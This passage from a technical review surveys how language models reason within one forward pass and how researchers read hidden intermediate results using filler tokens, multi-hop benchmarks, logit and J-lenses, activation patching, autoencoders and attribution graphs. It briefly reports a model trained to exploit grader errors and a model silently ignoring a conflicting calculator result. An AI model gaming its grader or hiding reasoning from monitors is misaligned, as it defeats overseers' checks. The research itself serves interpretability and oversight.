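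The content of the filler hardly matters. Opus 4.5 scored 50% with a row of ellipses and 51% with 300 words of dummy Latin. Two further tests showed that the extra positions cause the improvement. Greenblatt ran them because a reader suggested that the longer prompt might signal that a correct answer was expected. When he told the model that filler would follow and then left it out, accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as with the plain prompt. When he included the filler but called it a distraction, accuracy was 51.1%.

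Repetition may also help because of the causal mask, which lets a model process a problem's first words in light of the rest only when those words appear again in a second copy. That could explain why weaker models gain more from copies than from numbers. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 gain about equally from both.

Greenblatt's problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and filler may help only with that part. On pure arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each, giving Opus 4.5 ten copies of the problem raised its accuracy from 46% to 60%. Very long filler often lowered accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 53% to 32% with filler, but rose from 53% to 68% with ten copies of the problem.

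Astra improved by even more on competition mathematics. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, its accuracy rose from 77.1% by 9.5 points with the numbers from 1 to 100, 12.4 points with the numbers to 500, and 11.6 points with the numbers to 1,000. Accuracy didn't change on three other tasks, including the chain of lookups, but Astra already scored 99% or 100% on all three and had little room to improve. The numbers to 500 raised accuracy by 3.7 points on both GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and a hashing task. On a strategy task with numerical answers, just ten numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points, and the paper doesn't explain why.

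Filler tokens don't lengthen the longest path through a standard transformer, so if such a model solves a problem only with filler, a lack of layers doesn't explain why it failed without it. The model may have lacked room to hold several partial results at once, or it may have benefited from making several attempts in parallel. A lack of layers is harder to rule out for Astra, because filler can lengthen the path in some looped designs.

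### Chains of remembered facts

Mathematics problems leave it unclear how many steps a model took. Multi-hop questions are better in this respect, because the researcher chooses the steps.

Multi-hop questions are also easy to answer without working out the intermediate step. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" together so often that it answers correctly without working out the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

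Invented facts avoid this problem completely, but large models may handle them differently from facts learned in pretraining. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, couldn't combine two of them, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. That fits the experiments with small models, where the second hop needed a copy of the fact in the upper layers. A natural fact is more likely to have a copy there.

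Greenblatt joined natural facts in unusual ways, as in "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" He chose the question types so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the individual facts right, and 97% of the full questions when it could reason first, so a wrong immediate answer usually means the model failed to combine the facts. The table gives the percentage of correct immediate answers.

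| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60 | 34 |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. With filler, Gemini correctly answered some three-hop questions that it missed without filler, even though, by the argument above, it had enough layers for them.

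These results contradict a January 2023 forecast by Leo Gao, who suggested that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing. As a test, he proposed asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts. In a harder version, the model has to add the number of faces on a cube to Euler's age at death and name the element with that atomic number. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

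Rohan Subramani wrote 24 new prompts to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. He ran each prompt at least 20 times per model, and the provider reported zero reasoning tokens every time. Astra never did worse than Sol, and the new prompts removed most of his earlier suspicion that Astra scored well in mathematics because the problems were in its training data.

In his most informative series, every question ends by requiring the model to identify the inventor an airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how they specify the city the airport serves.

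| How the question specifies the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy fell from 100% to 20% as the description of the city got longer, which is good evidence that the extra links usually matter. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model could guess the inventor from that detail and ignore the river and the capital, but if Astra always did this, longer descriptions would not lower its accuracy. The difference between 70% and 62% is too small to mean much with 50 runs.

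Each percentage also comes from asking Astra one question repeatedly, so it measures how reliably the model answers that question and is weak evidence of how many similar questions it could answer. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. He calls the study unsystematic and warns that the hop counts on his charts may be off by one. He also accepts that Astra may skip steps in some questions, though he thinks this is unlikely for most.

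### Long calculations

The LatentMathBench benchmark uses much longer chains. A program generates random lists of instructions for a few variables, such as "d = c + d", and the model must give the final value of one of them. Each line ends with an unfinished comment of the form "d is now ...", which gives the model extra positions to work in. The number of lines at which a model succeeded half the time was about four times as high for Astra as for Sol, the next-best OpenAI model, and about seven times as high as for GPT-4.

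The benchmark's author then found that Astra could predict some results without doing all the steps, particularly in long tests with only one variable. This is possible because multiplication and division make some results much likelier than others. For example, whole-number division of a small number by a larger one always gives zero, whatever happened earlier in the calculation. The author added two versions, one that only swaps values and another that uses addition, subtraction and XOR (a bit-by-bit comparison). These operations can produce any value, so the most obvious shortcuts no longer work. All the models scored lower on the new versions, and Astra's lead shrank to a factor of about three.

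Even the corrected versions don't measure how many serial steps a model takes. A list of swaps is the same as the cup problem, which a network can solve by combining swaps in pairs. In principle, the same method works for arithmetic on a limited range of values. A model that handles a list three times as long may need only one or two extra rounds of combining.

### Why a right answer doesn't show the route

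The same problem affects the lookup task, in which Astra scored 100% on chains of up to ten hops. Because the prompt supplied the table, a network could reach the same answer by following ten links one at a time or by using four rounds of pointer doubling. When the facts are stored in the weights, as in the airport questions, each lookup usually can't start until the previous one finishes.

Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5 on multi-hop questions with supplied tables and from memory. Each hop had its own table with every possible entry, so the model only had to match text. When he also repeated the problem and the tables, it got all the two-hop and three-hop questions right, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. From memory, it did worse than Opus 4, which got 31% on two hops and 7% on three. These results show that a hop through a supplied table and a hop through a remembered fact should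 be counted as different units. They don't prove that Opus 4.5 used doubling on the tables, since three or four lookups in a row would also fit into its layers.

Recalling many facts at once seems to be hard in itself, even when the order of the lookups doesn't matter. Greenblatt also asked models to add up several independent facts, such as people's ages at death. The models did better on these sums than on chains with the same number of facts, but the difference was smaller than he had expected.

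The time a person takes to solve a problem is an even poorer guide to the number of steps. For example, eight tentacles can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways. A student may need three minutes to work this out, but the calculation takes only three multiplications. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a separate time horizon for each benchmark, and these differ greatly.

| Task | GPT-5.5's accuracy | Astra's accuracy | Astra's horizon |
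|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (finding the rule behind a grid pattern) | 1% | 55% | 5.7 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds |
| Tower of London (planning moves between pegs) | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

The minutes a person needs don't measure serial steps, since Astra's limit in minutes differs widely between rows. It succeeds about half the time both on mathematics problems that take a strong student 24 minutes and on KenKen puzzles that take a person 15 seconds. Subramani observes the same mismatch in his own questions. The non-puzzle questions that Astra often gets wrong would take a person who knew all the relevant facts less than two minutes.

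A 20-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean 20 minutes of hidden planning. Whether a model can work out a given plan depends on whether the plan resembles the mathematics, where Astra is strong, or the puzzles, where a person may have to try one move, see where it leads and back out.

A low score may understate what a model can do, because scores depend on the prompt. On questions that ask for the sum of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 65% with no solved examples, and 85% when Greenblatt repeated the question five times. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the provider's count of reasoning tokens is complete. For Astra, the main evidence that the count is complete is the model's failures. It missed a question about Einstein's birth city four times out of five, which should not happen if it were writing out hidden reasoning.

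None of this explains how Astra improved. Subramani suspects that its reported design is responsible. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, which reuses its layers and so gets another chance to look up facts stored in the early ones. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, but he argues that some specific mechanism must make the additional lookups possible. The scores can't identify that mechanism, because an ordinary transformer with more copies of each fact in its upper layers could give the same one-word answers.

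## Reading and changing intermediate results layer by layer

Researchers who run a model themselves can record every residual stream vector in a forward pass, as well as the model's answer. They then try to turn the vectors into words, or change one and see whether the answer changes.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the model's output layer to the vector hₗ from a lower layer l. It normalizes the vector, multiplies it by the output matrix W_U to score every token, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

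pₗ = softmax(W_U · norm(hₗ))

Layers only add to the residual stream, so this is the prediction the model would make if every layer above l added nothing. The method relies on layer l representing information in the same format as the top layer, which is roughly true for the last few layers. In earlier layers, the lens often returns noise even when the vector contains the answer, so not finding a word there is weak evidence that the vector lacks it.

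With the family stories that Curth and colleagues used, words for relatives became readable only about two-thirds of the way up the layers, in models from 120 million to 14 billion parameters. The exact point varied between model families but was similar within each one. Since the architectures are much alike, some of that variation probably reflects the vector format each model learned in training rather than how early it computed the answer.

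The lens may also find a word that never reaches the output. On ten-hop stories, the right answer ranked first in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, but in only 10% at the last layer, where a row of underscores often ranked higher. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was wrong for this model.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and others introduced in 2023, learns a correction for each layer:

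pₗ = softmax(W_U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Training adjusts the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ until the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This compensates for the change of format, but it also biases the readout toward the final answer. Suppose a middle layer has identified John Lennon and the model will eventually answer "Yoko Ono". The correction does best in training if it outputs "Yoko Ono" at that layer, even though the model hasn't looked her up yet. Someone who wants to see the intermediate step may therefore learn more from the cruder lens.

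### Activation patching

To find out whether the model uses what a lens shows, researchers change the vector. Activation patching takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original text, and the researcher stores all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same text with one word changed, so that its answer changes too.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted text again, but the researcher overwrites the vector at one layer and one position with the stored one. The layers above then compute as usual.

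Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story about siblings, so that the answer went from "brother" to "uncle", for example. They measured how much of the original answer each patch restored:

recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

D is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. If D is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the recovery is 3/6, or one half.

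A patch to the changed word's embedding always restores the answer completely, and so does a patch to the last position at the top layer. Patching the layers in between shows where the information is. When a patch at the changed word stops restoring the answer, other positions have already copied what they need from it. When a patch at the last position starts restoring the answer, everything relevant has arrived there. Patching every position at every layer of a 40-layer model takes 2,400 runs for each changed word in a 60-token story.

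The method assumes that a value matters if restoring it changes the answer and doesn't matter otherwise, but the second assumption often fails. In models trained on the family task, Curth and colleagues found that restoring "brother" in a story that now said "uncle" had little effect, while restoring "uncle" in a story that now said "brother" worked well. The models had learned to pay more attention to "uncle", which is harder to combine with other relations, so later positions already held copies of "uncle" that remained after the patch overwrote one.

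Backup components cause a similar problem when researchers delete a value instead of restoring it. In 2023, McGrath and others found that when they disabled one attention layer, a later layer often made up for the loss, which they called the hydra effect. A component can therefore matter in a normal run and still appear unimportant when researchers remove it.

### A two-hop question in forty layers

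To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify the song's performer, John Lennon (the bridge), and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how six open models process questions like this. They built 82,020 questions from the database Wikidata and removed those a model could answer from the shortened prompts "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", since it could be guessing.

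They read the vectors mainly with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a recorded vector into a new prompt. The prompt lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder. If the model then names John Lennon, they count Lennon as present in the vector. Patchscopes can find names at lower layers than the logit lens.

For questions that the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the average sequence was as follows:

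- Around layer 8, Lennon becomes readable at the position of "Imagine".
- Around layer 15, information from "Imagine" reaches the last position, "is".
- Around layer 17, Ono becomes readable at the last position.
- Around layer 33, a feed-forward step first favours the output word over all others.

Biran and colleagues tested for the transfer by blocking attention from the last position to "Imagine" in seven layers at a time and checking whether the answer changed. They also looked for a representation of Lennon at the last position. In 82% of these questions, at least one of their tests found a transfer.

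The sequence is less certain for any single question. Patchscopes found the bridge at "Imagine" in only 49% of the questions that this model got right, so the model may have answered others in a different way. Lennon also became readable at the last position at layer 18 on average, later than Ono did, so the model may be moving something other than his name between the positions.

Biran and colleagues then studied questions that a model got wrong even though it gave both facts correctly when asked separately. They proposed that the first hop finishes too late. If the model identifies Lennon only in layer 12, the layers that can retrieve whom he married may come earlier. To test this, they invented back-patching. They record a vector at a high layer, run the same question again, and put the vector into a lower layer at the same position. The lower layers then process a result that normally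 appears only in higher layers.

The table gives the average layer at which the bridge first became readable, and the share of failures that back-patching fixed.

| Model (layers) | Bridge readable: correct answers | Bridge readable: failures | Fixed by patching at "Imagine" | Fixed by patching at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
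| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The fixes are good evidence that the needed knowledge was in the model and that another pass through the lower layers could retrieve it. But a question counts as fixed if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some successes may be due to chance. Nobody knows in advance which pair will work, and Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical way to answer questions.

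The evidence that lateness causes the failures is weaker. The bridge appeared later in failures in only four of the six models, and the delay was more than about two layers only in Llama 3 8B. Back-patching also gives the model both more layers to work with and access to facts stored in lower layers, so either could explain why it helps. The small models that never saw certain facts in a second hop found the bridge in time and still failed, which makes access to stored facts a more convincing explanation.

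In 33–65% of the failures, Patchscopes could get the correct final answer from the vector at the last position. The model may have computed the answer and then lost it, or Patchscopes may have completed the second hop itself, since it sends the vector through the model's layers again, much as back-patching does.

### What the upper layers do

If the answer is often readable by the middle layers, it isn't obvious what the upper half of the model is for. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school math problems for most measurements.

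They first compared the size of each layer's update with the size of the residual stream it adds to. The ratio was steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few. The ratio is only a rough guide to a layer's importance. The residual stream grows as layers add to it, so an update of the same size changes it proportionally less in later layers.

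Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the other layers' updates changed. Skipping a layer in the upper half affected the next token about as much as skipping a lower one. But it barely changed the other upper layers' updates, and it had almost no effect on later positions, apart from a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the upper half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and doesn't produce results for later steps to build on.

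The path rule partly explains this. A result from layer 75 of 80 can influence later positions only through the five layers above it or by changing the written token, and the text in this experiment was fixed. The rule doesn't explain why layer 45 has so little influence, since 35 layers above it could use its output.

To see whether harder problems use more layers, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score:

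depth score = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l on the computation at later positions. The score rises when influence shifts to higher layers. In tests with 20 examples at each level, it didn't rise with the difficulty of competition math problems or the number of hops in factual questions.

Curth and colleagues got a partly different result. In the largest Phi and Qwen2.5 models they tested, and in Llama 3.1 8B, the right relation began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. In the patching experiments, models started mixing information between positions in lower layers when the stories were longer. In a second set of stories with more varied relations, information again left the changed word earlier for longer stories, but this time it did not reach the last position earlier.

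These findings conflict less than they seem to. A model that starts work earlier uses more layers, but its depth score falls because the extra influence is in the early layers. The depth score also averages over many positions in an answer. If the answer includes written steps, the model can use more tokens on a harder problem without using more layers for any one token. Curth and colleagues allowed only a single answer token, so their experiment better tests what happens in one forward pass. However, they patched at most 30 stories per setting, and none of their models was as large as Llama 3.1 70B.

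Both groups found that training can change how a model uses its layers. When Csordás and colleagues trained models from scratch on math problems, later steps of a calculation did use higher layers. Curth and colleagues retrained GPT-2 and Pythia on the family stories. When they updated all the weights, the models used many more layers to combine relations and needed more for longer chains. But these models also lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. A general-purpose model may use most of its layers for ordinary text, which leaves fewer for long chains.

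Csordás and colleagues report that Gromov and others deleted half of a model's layers with little effect on a test of general knowledge, but a larger effect on math. Lad and others describe four typical stages, in which the model assembles tokens into words, builds features, combines them into candidate predictions, and sharpens the final choice. These stages describe an average pass, so researchers can't use them to locate a particular intermediate result.

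Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the vectors in Qwen 2.5 14B from those in the 1.5B model. Each layer matched best with the layer at the same relative depth, so they argue that the larger model takes smaller steps through the same computation. But this measure, like the size of an update, depends on the whole vector. If reasoning used only a small part of each vector, the vectors of two models could match closely overall even if the models reasoned differently.

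### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that in Anthropic's Claude models, a small part of the vector does carry much of the reasoning. They found it with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which replaces the tuned lens's learned correction with a measured one:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_top,t′ / ∂hₗ,t over t, t′ ≥ t and 1,000 texts

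pₗ = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at layer l and position t would shift the top-layer vector at position t or any later position. Averaging over many texts gives the general effect of that change. The resulting words are therefore those the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. If Jₗ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens.

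When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the residual stream, so Gurnee and colleagues could swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate word in this way produced the answer that fits the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the stack than swapping the answer, so the swap probably doesn't work just because the "spider" direction also encodes 8.

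They also built a separate vector for each bridge from prompts that imply it, and split that vector in two. The part made up of a few J-lens directions, which they call the J-space component, accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variation. Swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space in higher layers. Someone measuring whole vectors could easily miss a component this small.

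When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results appeared in order. The J-lens ranked 21 highest about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 near the end. Patching confirmed that these layers mattered to the calculation. Csordás and colleagues had found no such order in a simple calculation by Llama 3.1 8B, where every number in the prompt stopped mattering around the middle layers. The models and methods differ too much to say which result is typical, but the upper half of a large model can evidently do more than refine a prediction.

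The J-lens can also reveal a word that the model doesn't use for its current task. While Sonnet 4.5 processed Spanish passages, "Spanish" was readable whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the task was to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. Continuing the passage didn't depend on it, since the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

The reverse happened with text broken into lines of similar length. The model ended its own lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, yet numbers appeared in the J-lens only when a question required them. In that case, changing the forties to the sixties changed an answer from 46 to 65, but the same change had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

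The lens can identify only concepts that fit into one token, and its output is mostly noise in the lowest third of the layers. Swaps failed on at least 30% of the two-hop questions. In a separate test, they worked well for countries but poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in J-space directions that the lens doesn't capture.

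### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words can't express "the user is probably a Russian speaker writing in English". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains models to describe a vector in full sentences. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer, describes a vector in up to about 500 tokens. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to produce the original vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

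They measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always returning the average vector. Before reinforcement learning, both copies learn from Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking at a given point in a text. That brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

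The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them in other ways. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the two copies hadn't developed a private code. The descriptions also predicted known facts about the input better as training went on.

The researchers tested a causal claim with a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before Opus 4.6 wrote anything, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own vector. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded only about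 half the time, and some of the endings were garbled.

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model has just read. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than names or quotations, or when they recur at several neighbouring positions. Researchers can check statements about the text against the text itself, but they have no similar check for statements about what the model believes.

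The verbalizer is a capable language model, so its description could include inferences that the vector doesn't contain. It could also leave out small components, because omitting them lowers FVE very little. If the J-space component matters as much in Opus 4.6 as in the Claude models Gurnee and colleagues tested, a description could omit an important bridge this way.

Each autoencoder also reads only one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers. An autoencoder for a layer just below the middle showed that the model represented these errors as a group. Another, for a layer two-thirds of the way up, described individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

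### When the next step isn't written yet

The rabbit experiment shows that a vector can contain plans for text several words ahead. Gurnee and colleagues found the same in a couplet that Claude was going to end with "coming fight". At the start of the second line, the J-lens already showed "fight". When they swapped it for "light" at every position, the model wrote "morning light", so the planned last word had also affected the word before it. An investigator can therefore learn something about a sentence before the model writes it.

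A model may also work on something that never appears in its output. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in higher layers, before the top layers returned to spelling the word.

But a vector can't contain a result that the model hasn't computed. Take the model that follows eight pointers by writing down every stop. Just before it writes the first stop, 12, an accurate lens might show 12 and perhaps a plan to keep going. It can't show the final answer, 2, because no cell in the grid has computed it. If the model samples a wrong number at the third stop, the later cells will compute something else.

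When a model writes out its steps, each forward pass may also contain fewer intermediate results to find. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position in a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. On school math problems, this hurt performance far more when the model had to answer immediately than when it could write out its solution. When it could write down intermediate results, the model depended less on holding them in its layers.

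To follow a long written solution, an investigator therefore has to wait for the model to generate the text and then read the vectors at each new position. A J-lens readout takes a few matrix multiplications, but a natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every vector, or two million tokens to cover a single layer of a 4,000-token solution. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply the autoencoder at every position in texts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

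Even a complete set of readings doesn't show how the intermediate results affect one another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, along with a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its intermediate results suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and later relied on that result instead of the calculator's. To check this, the researchers had to trace the influence of earlier positions on the answer with an attribution graph.

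## Attribution graphs within and across token positions

An attribution graph maps how the parts of a model's computation combined to produce one output token. In the rigged-calculator example, Opus 4.6 seemed to have worked out 491, and a graph can show whether that number contributed to its answer.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build these graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models.

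### How to build a graph

The main obstacle to building a readable attribution graph is the feed-forward step in each layer. Its neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a map of neurons is hard to read. Each neuron also applies a nonlinear function, so researchers can't simply divide its output into contributions from its inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the feed-forward steps, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, artificial neurons that are inactive most of the time because training penalizes activity. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every layer above it:

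aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ · hₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ Dₖ→ₗ · aₖ

Here hₗ is the residual stream, aₗ is the list of feature activations at layer l, and ŷₗ is the estimate of that layer's feed-forward output. The matrices E and D are learned, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token.

The researchers then adapt the substitute to one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and, in the substitute, fix the attention patterns (the weights each position gives to the positions it reads) and the numbers that normalization divides by at their values from that run. At each layer and position, they also add an error node equal to the difference between the true feed-forward output and the transcoder's estimate. The substitute then matches the original model's output exactly for this prompt.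 Error nodes have no inputs and no known meaning, so tracing backward stops when it reaches one.

With attention and normalization fixed, the thresholds are the only nonlinear part left. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is then a single number:

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

The weight w is the sum of the contributions from all routes from s to t that go through the residual stream and attention without passing through another feature. The values on the edges into a feature add up to its input. For example, if a feature for saying "Austin" gets 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and −1 from an error node, its input is 4. Every edge between features follows the path rule.

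Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths, then remove the least influential nodes and edges. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour than the full graph. A person then groups features that play the same role, such as several that respond to Texas.

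The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers still have to test it on the original. They suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features for saying a capital. Both groups then activate features for saying "Austin". The intermediate step, Texas, is computed between the input and output layers of a single forward pass and does not appear in the generated text.

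Lindsey and colleagues tested each link. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing them with features for places that weren't US states sometimes required a stronger change to work.

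The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas". Haiku therefore combined two lookups with a learned association between the two cities. Researchers who score only the answer usually assume that a model uses either the lookups or the association.

These interventions used one prompt, so they don't show how often such a change works. The J-lens swaps described earlier covered 50 questions and give a better idea.

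### A rhyme at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku completed the carrot couplet from the experiment with Opus 4.6. The first line ends in "grab it", and Haiku followed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces "rabbit", the last word of a rhyming couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku, back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these influenced the last word several tokens later.

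To check the location, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green" at each token separately. The probability of the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

The graph for "rabbit" couldn't show whether the plan also affected the words between the line break and "rabbit". A second graph, for the word "like", contained the same "rabbit" features at the line break and showed them promoting features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to something that could lead to "habit".

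The representation of Texas contributes to a single output token, while that of the planned rhyme affects several through the key-value cache. This rhyme planning looks like the pre-caching that small models learn.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack features for some words, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan.

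### Rhymes in open models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition of planning, in which an internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write both that word (forward planning) and a suitable lead-in to it (backward planning). Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for attribution graphs.

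The largest model, Qwen-3 14B, could make very short plans. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct next word is "an", because "accountant" follows. Qwen-3 14B was right in more than 80% of the cases that needed "an", while the two smallest models always predicted "a". In this model, "accountant" features activated features that favour the right article. Switching off such features made models worse at predicting "an". Multiplying their activations by five improved predictions on examples that a model had got wrong, including in mid-sized models.

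In the couplets, by contrast, Qwen-3 14B usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with features for another sound. The larger models then used the new sound about 40% of the time, which is substantial given that they rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without the replacement. To check for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines and had the steered model complete each one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the altered lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones.

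Studies of smaller models found even less evidence of planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested the carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B and found that features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. *Planning or Improvisation* (2026) reports that steering several small open models at the line break never changed the rhyme. By that paper's estimate, these models are up to about a thousand times smaller than Haiku. Their transcoders also have far fewer features, so the weaker evidence could be due to the models or to the tools.

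The Dallas result has a closer match. According to Hanna and Ameisen, graphs of multi-hop questions in Gemma-2-2B look similar to those in Claude.

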